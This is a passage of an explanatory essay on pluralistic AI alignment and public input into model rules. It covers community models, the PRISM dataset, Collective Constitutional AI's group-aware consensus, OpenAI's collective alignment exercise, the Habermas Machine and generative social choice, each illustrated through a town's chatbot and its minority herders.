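### Combining community models

A third approach gives each community a model of its own. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which several small models assist a large one. The researchers made each small model by fine-tuning a copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on text from a different community. The default set has six, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and social media. Nobody has to retrain the large model, so the system can work with commercial models whose weights are secret.

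When a question comes in, each community model writes a comment on it. What happens next depends on the aim:

- For Overton pluralism, the large model receives all the comments and summarises them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it calculates the probability of each possible answer once for every comment, and the system takes a weighted average of the results.

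The researchers tested the system with six large models. On average, it raised the share of relevant values mentioned in answers by 68.5%, but with ChatGPT as the large model, answers still reflected only 29% of the values listed for each situation. In the steering test, the model had to pick the survey answer most common in a given American group. ChatGPT succeeded 53.1% of the time alone and 56.4% with the community models.

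The benefit also depended on whose text the community models were trained on. The six default models were trained mostly on American and other Western text. The system's predictions of national survey results improved by 25.8% for the United States but by only 9.3% for Nigeria. With the basic version of Llama2-13B, the predictions moved closer to Americans' answers (the distance fell from 0.283 to 0.217) but further from Nigerians' (it rose from 0.274 to 0.296).

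The design does make such a gap easier to fix. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures improved predictions for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, and adding an Asian model improved those for Japan and India by 5.2%. Results for other countries stayed about as good. One model for all of Africa is crude, though, and the herders would need enough written text of their own to train even a small one.

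Having a community model does not guarantee that a community's views will appear in the answer. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected at all in the large model's final text, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The more recent *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives by itself. A single model is simpler to run, but the town could no longer add the herders' view by plugging in another model.

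The weights matter too. The system's weighted average is

P(y | x) = w₁P₁(y | x) + w₂P₂(y | x) + … + w_kP_k(y | x)

where each P is the answer probabilities that follow from one community model's comment, and the weights add up to 1. Giving every model the same weight looks fair, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that a view can then gain influence by being split in two. Suppose the town has one model for the centre, where 80% want to close the street, and one for the farms, where 20% do. Somebody then replaces the centre's model with two, one for shopkeepers and one for the centre's other residents, and 80% of each want to close it.

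| Community models | Predicted support with equal weights | Predicted support with weights by population |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, farms | 50% | 50% |
| Shopkeepers, others in the centre, farms | 60% | 50% |

Equal weighting turns a tie into a majority even though nobody has changed their mind. Weights based on population prevent this, because the two new models share the centre's half between them. But population weights also give a community with 1% of the population a weight of only 1%. A council that wants to know how many residents support the plan should use population weights. When it lists arguments to discuss at the meeting, it can reasonably give small groups more space than their share of the population, provided it tells people so.

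### Who picks the model

The council also has to choose the large model itself, and a natural way is to let some residents try several and rate them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it could matter which residents the council picks.

The PRISM Alignment Dataset draws on 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly matched the census. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect"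 and continued the conversation with their favourite model. Because the dataset links every rating to a participant's profile, researchers can recalculate the results for any group of participants.

The rankings varied considerably between groups. One version of Meta's Llama ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Rankings also depended on the subject, since some models did well on controversial questions but not on ordinary ones.

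Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people at random from the representative samples, and other panels of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how the rest of the population had rated that model.

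Small panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the American data, panels of men tended to make worse choices for the whole population than mixed panels did. Panels of white participants tended to make better choices for the whole population than representative panels of the same size, but worse choices for people who weren't white. A council that judged panels by average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the white panel, even though it served people who weren't white less well.

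No choice of panel would have pleased most people. Even the most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others picked at random.

These preferences reflected more than values. Participants rated longer answers higher and refusals lower, and all the answers were short because the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. The models date from 2023, and the participants were English speakers who do paid online tasks. The finding that the panel matters should still hold for newer models, though the particular rankings won't.

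The survey also suggests that not everyone wants a model that shares their values. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that a model should be factual and helpful, but their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values varied widely around an average of 54 out of 100.

### Where steering goes wrong

All three methods use groups, and a group label can produce a stereotype. For example, as noted earlier, models imitating people with impaired vision sounded more like outsiders than like members of that group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ. If the farmers and the centre agree that the school street should be car-free, a model that gives them opposite views shows a disagreement that doesn't exist. Recorded answers from real farmers are better evidence than the label "farmer", but they can still mislead if the questionnaire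 left out the option the farmers wanted.

A steered model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one area of work, models that differed greatly on this measure made about equally accurate decisions. A chatbot steered towards accessibility might recommend exemptions for disabled drivers because most towns have them. It would pass a test on ordinary streets but fail on an unusual one, such as a lane too narrow for both a wheelchair and a parked car.

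Defining groups more narrowly reduces stereotyping but leaves fewer people in each group to learn from. If 60% of a random sample of 40 people support a plan, the true figure for their group could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. With 10 people, the range is roughly 30% to 90%. Statisticians can make these estimates more stable by using data from larger groups, but this pulls the small group's figure towards everyone else's, which is the flattening that steering was meant to avoid. A town has an advantage over a national survey because if only 30 residents have limited mobility, town hall staff can ask all of them.

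Better estimates still wouldn't settle the matter. A chatbot can explain the plan to each resident in terms of her own priorities, but the council can adopt only one plan, and the street will be either open or closed to cars. Steering may make the decision harder if everyone arrives at the meeting with a well-written case for what they already thought. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that favours the worst-off group, does produce a single policy, but only after somebody has chosen how to compare the groups' losses. For a public decision, an answer that covers the range of views is more useful than one fitted to the person who asked.

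Facts shouldn't vary with the user's profile. The chatbot should give the same deadline for objecting to the plan to a resident who says she trusts the council and to one who says she doesn't.

### Who sets the limits

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) ask how far a model should adapt to each user. They observe that developers already fit models to particular people. In one early Anthropic dataset, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback, which the paper calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Letting users adjust a model would make the fitting explicit and could help people whose dialect, disability or outlook a model fitted to the average user doesn't accommodate.

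The paper argues for limits because a model fitted to one person can harm that person and others. It may confirm what she already believes, which could deepen political divisions across a society. Its responses may reflect assumptions about her based on the groups she seems to belong to. To adapt to her, the service has to collect personal information, such as whether she uses a wheelchair. Some users would also ask for a model that produces racist abuse. These were mostly predictions drawn from research on social media and search engines, since ChatGPT did not yet adapt to individual users in this way. Products have since added personal memory, as Ziems and colleagues note, but the size of these effects remains uncertain.

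Kirk and colleagues divide the authority to set limits among three tiers. In the first, national or international law forbids certain outputs, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. In the second, the organisation that provides the technology adds its own prohibitions or requirements, for instance that the model present several viewpoints on contentious topics. In the third, users adjust whatever the first two tiers leave open.

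When the tiers conflict, the higher one prevails. The chatbot will not write threats against a councillor, even if a user asks, because the law forbids them. If the council requires every answer about car-free streets to mention both sides, a user who wants only the arguments against them may still get both.

A community has no tier of its own in this scheme. The town has a say because it runs a chatbot, which makes it a provider. The herders have no say unless the council gives them one, and neither does a religious or linguistic minority scattered over many towns. Even the council's say depends on its contract, because the company that supplies the model can impose tighter limits on everyone who builds on it.

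The scheme also relies on the state to set reasonable limits. Kirk and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might express different political views "within the limits of liberal democratic values". Not all governments share those values, and some have written their own into rules for AI. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies offering such services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The same article also requires them to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity and belief. A member of a minority may therefore have some protection against insulting answers, but she can't count on an answer from her own political perspective if the authorities consider that perspective contrary to official values. A local government that wanted its chatbot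 to cover the full range of residents' opinions would face the same restriction.

The United States has instead used its buying power. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. It allowed partisan judgments that a user asks for, so it targeted default behaviour more than steering by users.

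Any customer may specify what it wants to buy, as the town does when it writes instructions for its chatbot, but a national government is a far larger customer. Although the order doesn't bind town councils, a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change the defaults for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the federal government.

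## Public votes on the rules a model follows

A national government can influence a developer's defaults by threatening to buy elsewhere, and the public might influence them by voting, if developers allow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried something like this with about 1,000 people. Anthropic's participants wrote principles for a chatbot and voted on them. OpenAI's participants ranked sample answers, and the company compared their rankings with its existing rules.

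### From votes to opinion groups

Anthropic used Polis, an online voting tool that public bodies in Taiwan and Finland have also used. The organisers begin with a few example statements, called seeds. Participants vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on one statement after another. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't argue with each other.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis turns this table into a map using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. The first axis is the combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second is the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. People who voted alike appear close together on the map, whatever their age, job or religion.

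Polis then divides the map into opinion groups with another standard technique, k-means clustering. The software places a chosen number of centres on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its participants, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Because the software groups people only by their votes, herders may all land in one group or be spread across several, alongside people with no experience of cattle.

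Finally, each statement gets a score for group-aware consensus (GAC). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the formula for a statement s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × … × P(agree | last group, s)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group votes "Agree". It is an estimate because most people vote on only some statements. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a small group that dislikes a statement can lower the score as much as a large one can.

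### What a small group gains from the score

Suppose a developer holds a national vote on how its chatbot should handle questions about land, and the software sorts participants into two opinion groups, one with 90% of them and the other with 10%. One person proposes that the chatbot should treat the land register as correct, and another proposes that it should ask about local custom before giving advice.

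| Proposed rule | Approval in the 90% group | Approval in the 10% group | Overall support | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the register as correct | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.475 |
| Ask about local custom | 40% | 95% | 45.5% | 0.38 |

A simple majority vote would adopt the rule about the register by a large majority. Under group-aware consensus, both rules fall well short of 0.723, the cut-off in Anthropic's exercise, so neither group can get the rule it wants. Even with 95% approval in the smaller group, the rule about custom would need about 76% approval in the larger one to reach the cut-off.

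When neither rule passes, the chatbot keeps its default behaviour. If training has taught it to assume that everyone owns their land by deed, it will keep assuming so. The power to block new rules helps people most when they are happy with the existing ones. People who live by customs that the training data barely mentions have less reason to be happy with the existing rules, so they benefit less from that power.

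"Pass" votes make this worse, since only "Agree" raises the score. The 40% approval in the larger group might come from 40% who agree, 10% who disagree and 50% who pass because they have never heard of common land. The rule about custom would then fail mainly because so many people know nothing about the subject, which will often be true of rules that matter to only a few places.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A rule with 90% approval in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five, so a cut-off that seems moderate for two groups is very demanding for five.

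A community too small to form its own group gets no protection. Suppose there are 1,000 participants, including ten herders who vote like their neighbours on everything except land. The software puts them in a group of 500. All ten reject the rule about the register, which affects them most, while 95% of everyone else approves it. Approval in their group is still 93%, and the rule passes easily with a score of 0.88.

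Each statement in Anthropic's exercise was judged separately. Some other selection methods choose a whole set of statements and give each group a share proportional to its size, so a group with 10% of the participants could expect some rules of its own.

### How Anthropic's participants wrote a constitution

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI. Huang and colleagues report that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The team could not balance the sample by race with the company's tools. It also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In 2023, when the survey took place, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, according to the paper. The filter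 made the answers more useful but excluded people who could be affected by chatbots without having used them.

Participants saw 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. The others included varied views, such as that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, or that it should protect free speech even when content might be harmful. Everyone had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

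The team's moderators cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they couldn't understand, and reworded others so they could keep them. They also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfil, including "The AI should be up to date with all current events". That was reasonable, because a list of principles doesn't give a model today's news. But a request for the chatbot to learn each year's grazing boundaries would fail for the same reason. People can use a vote like this to influence how a model behaves and what it prioritises, but hardly to supply it with local facts.

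Polis found two opinion groups. Surviving statements received at most about 139 votes each on average. A group with a tenth of the participants would therefore cast about 14 votes on a typical statement, and a single vote would change its approval rate by about seven percentage points. Group-aware consensus gives that unreliable rate as much influence as the larger group's much more reliable one.

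The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and wanted a public version of similar length, so that their training method would work without changes. They added the public's statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement they included scored 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so they left out more than half of the statements. Their engineering reason was sensible, but it meant that the length of a company document set the cut-off, and nobody had decided that 0.723 was the right amount of agreement for a rule.

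The paper mentions the alternative of keeping every statement and using each one in training in proportion to its score. A rule scoring 0.38 would then have had half as much influence as one scoring 0.76. In the land example, the smaller group would have had at least some effect on the model.

Researchers then merged similar statements so that no idea would count twice, and rewrote the results as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people merged the statements independently, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers gave every principle the same weight, although some probably mattered much more to participants than others, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

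Participants mostly agreed with one another, splitting roughly 87 to 13 on a typical statement. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines. The agreement may also reflect how general the statements were, since it is easy to vote for a respectful chatbot. The paper acknowledges that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, much as the experts interviewed about privacy accepted the word but understood it differently.

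### What the public's rules changed

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and accessibility for people with disabilities. It more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused on what the model should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the practice prompts and the random seeds. Any consistent difference between the models should come from the constitutions. The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning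 about 53% of comparisons.

The public's model scored lower for social bias on all nine dimensions of a test called BBQ: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The test asks questions that the given information can't settle, such as which of two people is bad with technology when the text mentions only their ages. A biased model tends to give the stereotyped answer. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to the principle about accessibility.

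However, the model trained on the public's rules was worse at matching the public's opinions. On OpinionQA, the collection of American survey questions, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative than the other model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than conservatives, and the public constitution didn't noticeably change that.

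Huang and colleagues believe this happened because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Its constitution required it to be impartial, and people who answer surveys rarely refuse in the way a chatbot does. If this explanation is right, the model scored lower on a test of whether it shares participants' opinions because it kept out of politics, as they had voted for it to do.

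The same caution could account for some of the improvement on BBQ, where the right answer to an unsettled question is that nobody can tell, but the researchers did not test this. The public's model was less evasive when they asked whether the moon landing was faked. It explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

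This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but much weaker evidence that the model obeys the public's rules, because the researchers had no direct measure of that. They also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group. The paper therefore doesn't show whether disabled participants, for example, got the rules they wanted.

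### What OpenAI asked its participants

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a procedure in which participants ranked answers to requests on sensitive subjects, rather than writing or voting on rules. They did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 requests and explained the choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth.

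The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. They could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English, a requirement that in many countries excludes most people outside the cities and the educated middle class. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 people in each of the other countries, too few to give a reliable picture of any one of them, let alone of a minority within it.

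OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers based on its reading of the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI gives a reason for caution about treating the 80% figure as an endorsement of the Spec. The ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training rather than the text. The average could also hide lower agreement outside the United States.

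OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read explanations from a million people. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure they would have recognised them as their own.

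OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others, and rejecting others on principle or because they weren't feasible. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, lists a rewording on political content among the adopted changes, and tailored political content and erotica among the deferred requests. OpenAI's reasons concerned risks that participants had no way to see while ranking four answers to one request, such as a campaign sending a million personalised messages or children getting hold of erotica. These risks are a fair objection to treating the rankings as instructions, but also to the design of the exercise, since OpenAI could have told participants about them and asked again.

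The more serious limit for minorities is that OpenAI looked only for preferences "shared across the crowd". If most of the Kenyan participants had wanted something that nobody else did, OpenAI would not have turned it into a proposal. Under group-aware consensus, a small group with its own voting pattern can at least block a rule. OpenAI recognises that disagreements between participants may reveal cultural divides that no single default can bridge, and suggests that later work could produce several defaults for people with different values. That would help the town far more than a better average, provided someone in the town could choose which default applied.

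### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI published the next version of the Spec within weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with "several other improvements" in the September 2025 update. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates describe changes on mental health, teenagers and other subjects, but mention no further exercise of this kind.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI's release note on the change, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention a public vote or survey. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited people to comment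 on the values, so the public took part after the company had chosen them.

Some of the new text could still help local users. According to Infobae, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style because the form of an answer should depend on the user's language, culture and preferences. The model may also adopt a particular perspective when a user or developer explicitly asks for one, though it shouldn't guess at one to please them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default to follow "relevant social norms". The town's custom of taking disputes to the yearly meeting is surely a relevant norm, but the model would have to know about the custom to follow it.

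OpenAI said in its March 2026 post about the Spec that any employee can propose a change and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Newsroom America quotes no outside body with a vote. OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the October revision left this chain of command essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of the instructions that nobody can override. Public input has the least effect on those instructions, since OpenAI is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, as it warned in 2025.

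The company also has its own interests to weigh. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. It may reject a rule that a thousand people want for that reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

Anthropic added at least one principle from its experiment to Claude's constitution. The Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, credits the research on Collective Constitutional AI for a principle on respect for disability rights. The complete public constitution remained an experiment. Anthropic's account of how it wrote its 2026 constitution does not describe another public vote.

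The participants with the most control over the wording influenced an experimental model. OpenAI's participants influenced the rules for widely used products but had no control over the wording. In both exercises, the company chose the participants and the questions.

Most of the arguments for giving the developer the final decision support a veto with published reasons, but don't show that it should also draft the rules and choose the questions. The developer is legally responsible for what it sells, and it can see patterns of misuse that participants can't. A thousand recruits also have no mandate from anybody. If Anthropic had promised to obey its American sample, a user in Kenya could reasonably have asked why 1,002 Americans should govern her chatbot. A developer could still promise to adopt whatever passes a fair vote unless it publishes a specific objection. OpenAI did part of this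 by explaining some of its decisions not to adopt participants' preferences. It also released the data, which lets outsiders look for preferences that the company passed over.

### A vote on the town's own instructions

The town could hold its own vote without waiting for a developer to hold another. CIP hoped that communities around the world would use methods like Anthropic's to train models suited to their own culture and circumstances. The town can't afford to train a model, but its council already writes the chatbot's standing instructions. The council could let residents propose and vote on these instructions, promise to adopt the winning ones, and put them into effect the next morning. The developer's limits would still apply.

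A local vote would avoid some of the faults of national votes. The council could hold it in the local language and offer paper ballots to people who don't go online. Huang and colleagues recommend more explanation and more time for communities with little experience of AI, and a town can provide both at its yearly meeting. Residents are much less likely than a national sample to vote "Pass" on the meadows.

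Even in a town, ten herders could easily be placed in a group of 500, where their votes would have little effect. The council could require a minimum level of approval in communities it names in advance, such as herders and residents with limited mobility, as well as in the groups that the software finds. People would then have to say which communities they belong to. If there were only ten herders, a published approval rate of 90% would show that exactly one had not approved, and neighbours might well guess who it was.

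The council should keep the instruction to explain legal appeals out of the vote. The resident who wants to fence off her strip of meadow may have no support in her opinion group or the rest of the town, so no score based on approval would protect that instruction for her.

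## AI in public deliberation and consultation

Residents who vote on the chatbot's instructions can accept or reject a proposal, but they can't rewrite it to meet one another's objections. People usually do that by talking, which takes time and is hard in a large group. Some researchers use language models for part of this work, either to draft statements that a group might accept or to summarize what thousands of people have written. Governments have begun to use similar tools before they make decisions.

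### From five opinions to one statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, one of the most thoroughly tested systems. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them discussed public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in groups of about five.

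Suppose five residents of the town use the system to discuss closing the main street to cars. Each first writes a short opinion in private. A language model then uses all five opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on statements that earlier groups rated highly.

A reward model then predicts, from what each resident wrote, how that resident would rank the 16 candidates. The researchers trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula, as developers do for chatbots, but it doesn't pool everyone's preferences into a single score.

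Next, the software uses these rankings to simulate an election under the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If no statement beats all the others, the rule rates chains of victories, in which A beats B and B beats C, by the narrowest victory in each chain. Near-copies don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written all 16 statements.

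The software runs this procedure several times to produce a few statements, which the residents themselves rank. They write private critiques of the winner, and the model uses these to draft revised statements. The residents rank those too, then choose between the two winners. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule doesn't protect a minority by itself. Suppose that three of the five residents live in the centre, two are farmers, and there are three statements:

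- A: close the main street to cars.
- B: close it, except when farmers are moving cattle.
- C: leave it open.

The three residents from the centre rank the options A, B, C, and the two farmers rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 3 to 2 and wins, although B is everyone's first or second choice. If one person from the centre prefers B to A, then B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 5 to 0. The farmers therefore depend on someone in the majority being willing to accommodate them, and on the reward model predicting that willingness correctly.

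### How the statements did

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

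Critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To check whether they just preferred whichever statement came last, the researchers also tested a version of the machine that revised its statements without using the critiques. Groups ranked those statements lower than the ones based on the critiques.

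Agreement within groups also rose, by about eight points on average on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (unanimity). In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, they discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose again, and on some questions the separate groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country grew from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence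 that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts.

Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but this one did not, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five residents wrongly believed that the farmers had another route for their cattle, the group's statement could well repeat the mistake.

### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues conclude that the machine incorporated dissenting voices. But they asked 155 outside raters to judge its statements and those of the human mediators, and found no statistical difference between the two sets in whether they included the minority's view. The raters did consider the machine better at capturing the majority's view.

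These findings are compatible because they concern different stages. The comparison with human mediators had no critique round, so the raters judged only first statements. The evidence that the machine gave extra weight to dissent comes from revised statements.

That evidence relies on software that converts text into numbers, which the researchers used to place every opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions must have had to put each statement where it was. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones.

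The machine therefore gave minority views proportional weight at first, and more weight after minorities objected. Human mediators might have shifted just as much if they had read critiques, but the experiment didn't give them any.

The measure also reduces each text to a position between yes and no. A revised statement could move towards the farmers' position by calling the closure a difficult decision, without mentioning cattle. A weight of 0.36 is good evidence that dissent affected the text, but weaker evidence that it kept the dissenters' reasons and conditions.

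Opinions still drifted towards the majority. Across the three main experiments, the side that began as the majority gained members in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority gained members in 20–26%. Some people may have changed position because they heard a better argument, and others may have given in, but these figures don't distinguish between the two.

These results come from groups of no more than five. One way to involve a thousand residents would be to seat them at 100 virtual tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and merge the statements in stages. If 100 of the residents were herders and one sat at each table, each herder would be outnumbered nine to one. Their concern could disappear from all 100 statements before anyone noticed that a tenth of the participants shared it. Seating some of the herders together would help, but the organisers would need to know which residents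 were herders.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the machine's design overemphasizes agreement and confines participation to a private, individual space. The second objection seems stronger to me.

The residents never speak to each other, so nobody from the centre can ask a farmer why he doesn't use another road. But writing in private helps people who would rather not contradict their neighbours in public. The AI doesn't have to produce a compromise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that a group statement can also record what the group agrees and disagrees on, which gives a later vote or negotiation a clear agenda.

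### Several statements with a guarantee

A council that is still finding out what residents think may want several statements of their views rather than one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a process that condenses many written opinions into a slate, a small set of statements that each express a whole point of view.

Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. The process matches each person to one statement, and each statement to an equal share of the people, n/k. The slate meets the guarantee if there is no group that satisfies all three of these conditions:

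- It has at least n/k members.
- Some possible statement exists that every member would rate at or above a certain level.
- Every member's assigned statement falls below that level.

With 100 residents (n) and five statements (k), n/k is 20, so any 20 residents who share a view are entitled to a statement. Suppose 60 residents want more car-free streets, 20 want them with exemptions for disabled drivers, and 20 farmers want the main street open whenever they move cattle. Every farmer would rate a statement about cattle 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. A slate of five arguments for car-free streets breaks the guarantee if no farmer rates any of them above 1. A slate with three statements for the first group and one for each of the others would meet it.

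The process builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement that would most satisfy a group of 20 residents, judging each group by its least satisfied member. It adds that statement, sets aside the 20 residents who like it most, and repeats the search among the rest.

At least one farmer must end up with a statement they rate at 5 or more. Until the process set aside the first farmer, all 20 were still waiting, so the statement about cattle was available and would have scored 5. The process chose the best statement it could find, so the one it chose at that point scored at least 5 with everyone it set aside, including that farmer.

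The guarantee doesn't ensure that the other 19 farmers do as well, although people who agree closely will often get the same statement. On a slate of five, it doesn't cover a group of 19 or the town's ten herders. It would cover the herders on a slate of ten, where n/k is 10. Whoever decides the length of the slate therefore also decides how small a group the guarantee can cover.

Having each statement represent an equal share of people keeps the slate from misleading readers. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), gives the example of a slate with one statement for a policy and one against it. If far more people hold one view than the other, giving both the same space misrepresents opinion.

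The proof assumes that a model can write the best possible statement for any set of people and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came to this, using a survey in which 100 US residents explained their views on abortion policy. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

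The team then produced a slate of five statements from those 100 people's opinions and showed it to 100 others. After the researchers matched each statement to 20 people, 84 of them said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is encouraging for a subject as divisive as abortion, but Americans have published a great deal about it, so a model has plenty of text from which to infer what someone thinks. It has much less text from which to infer herders' views, and if it misjudges their ratings, the guarantee no longer applies to them.

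### Debates between simulated people

Some systems have no human participants. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents software in which language models play the people a policy would affect. One module selects the characters and the values each holds. Another runs a structured debate in which each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. A third assesses the resulting proposals against several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

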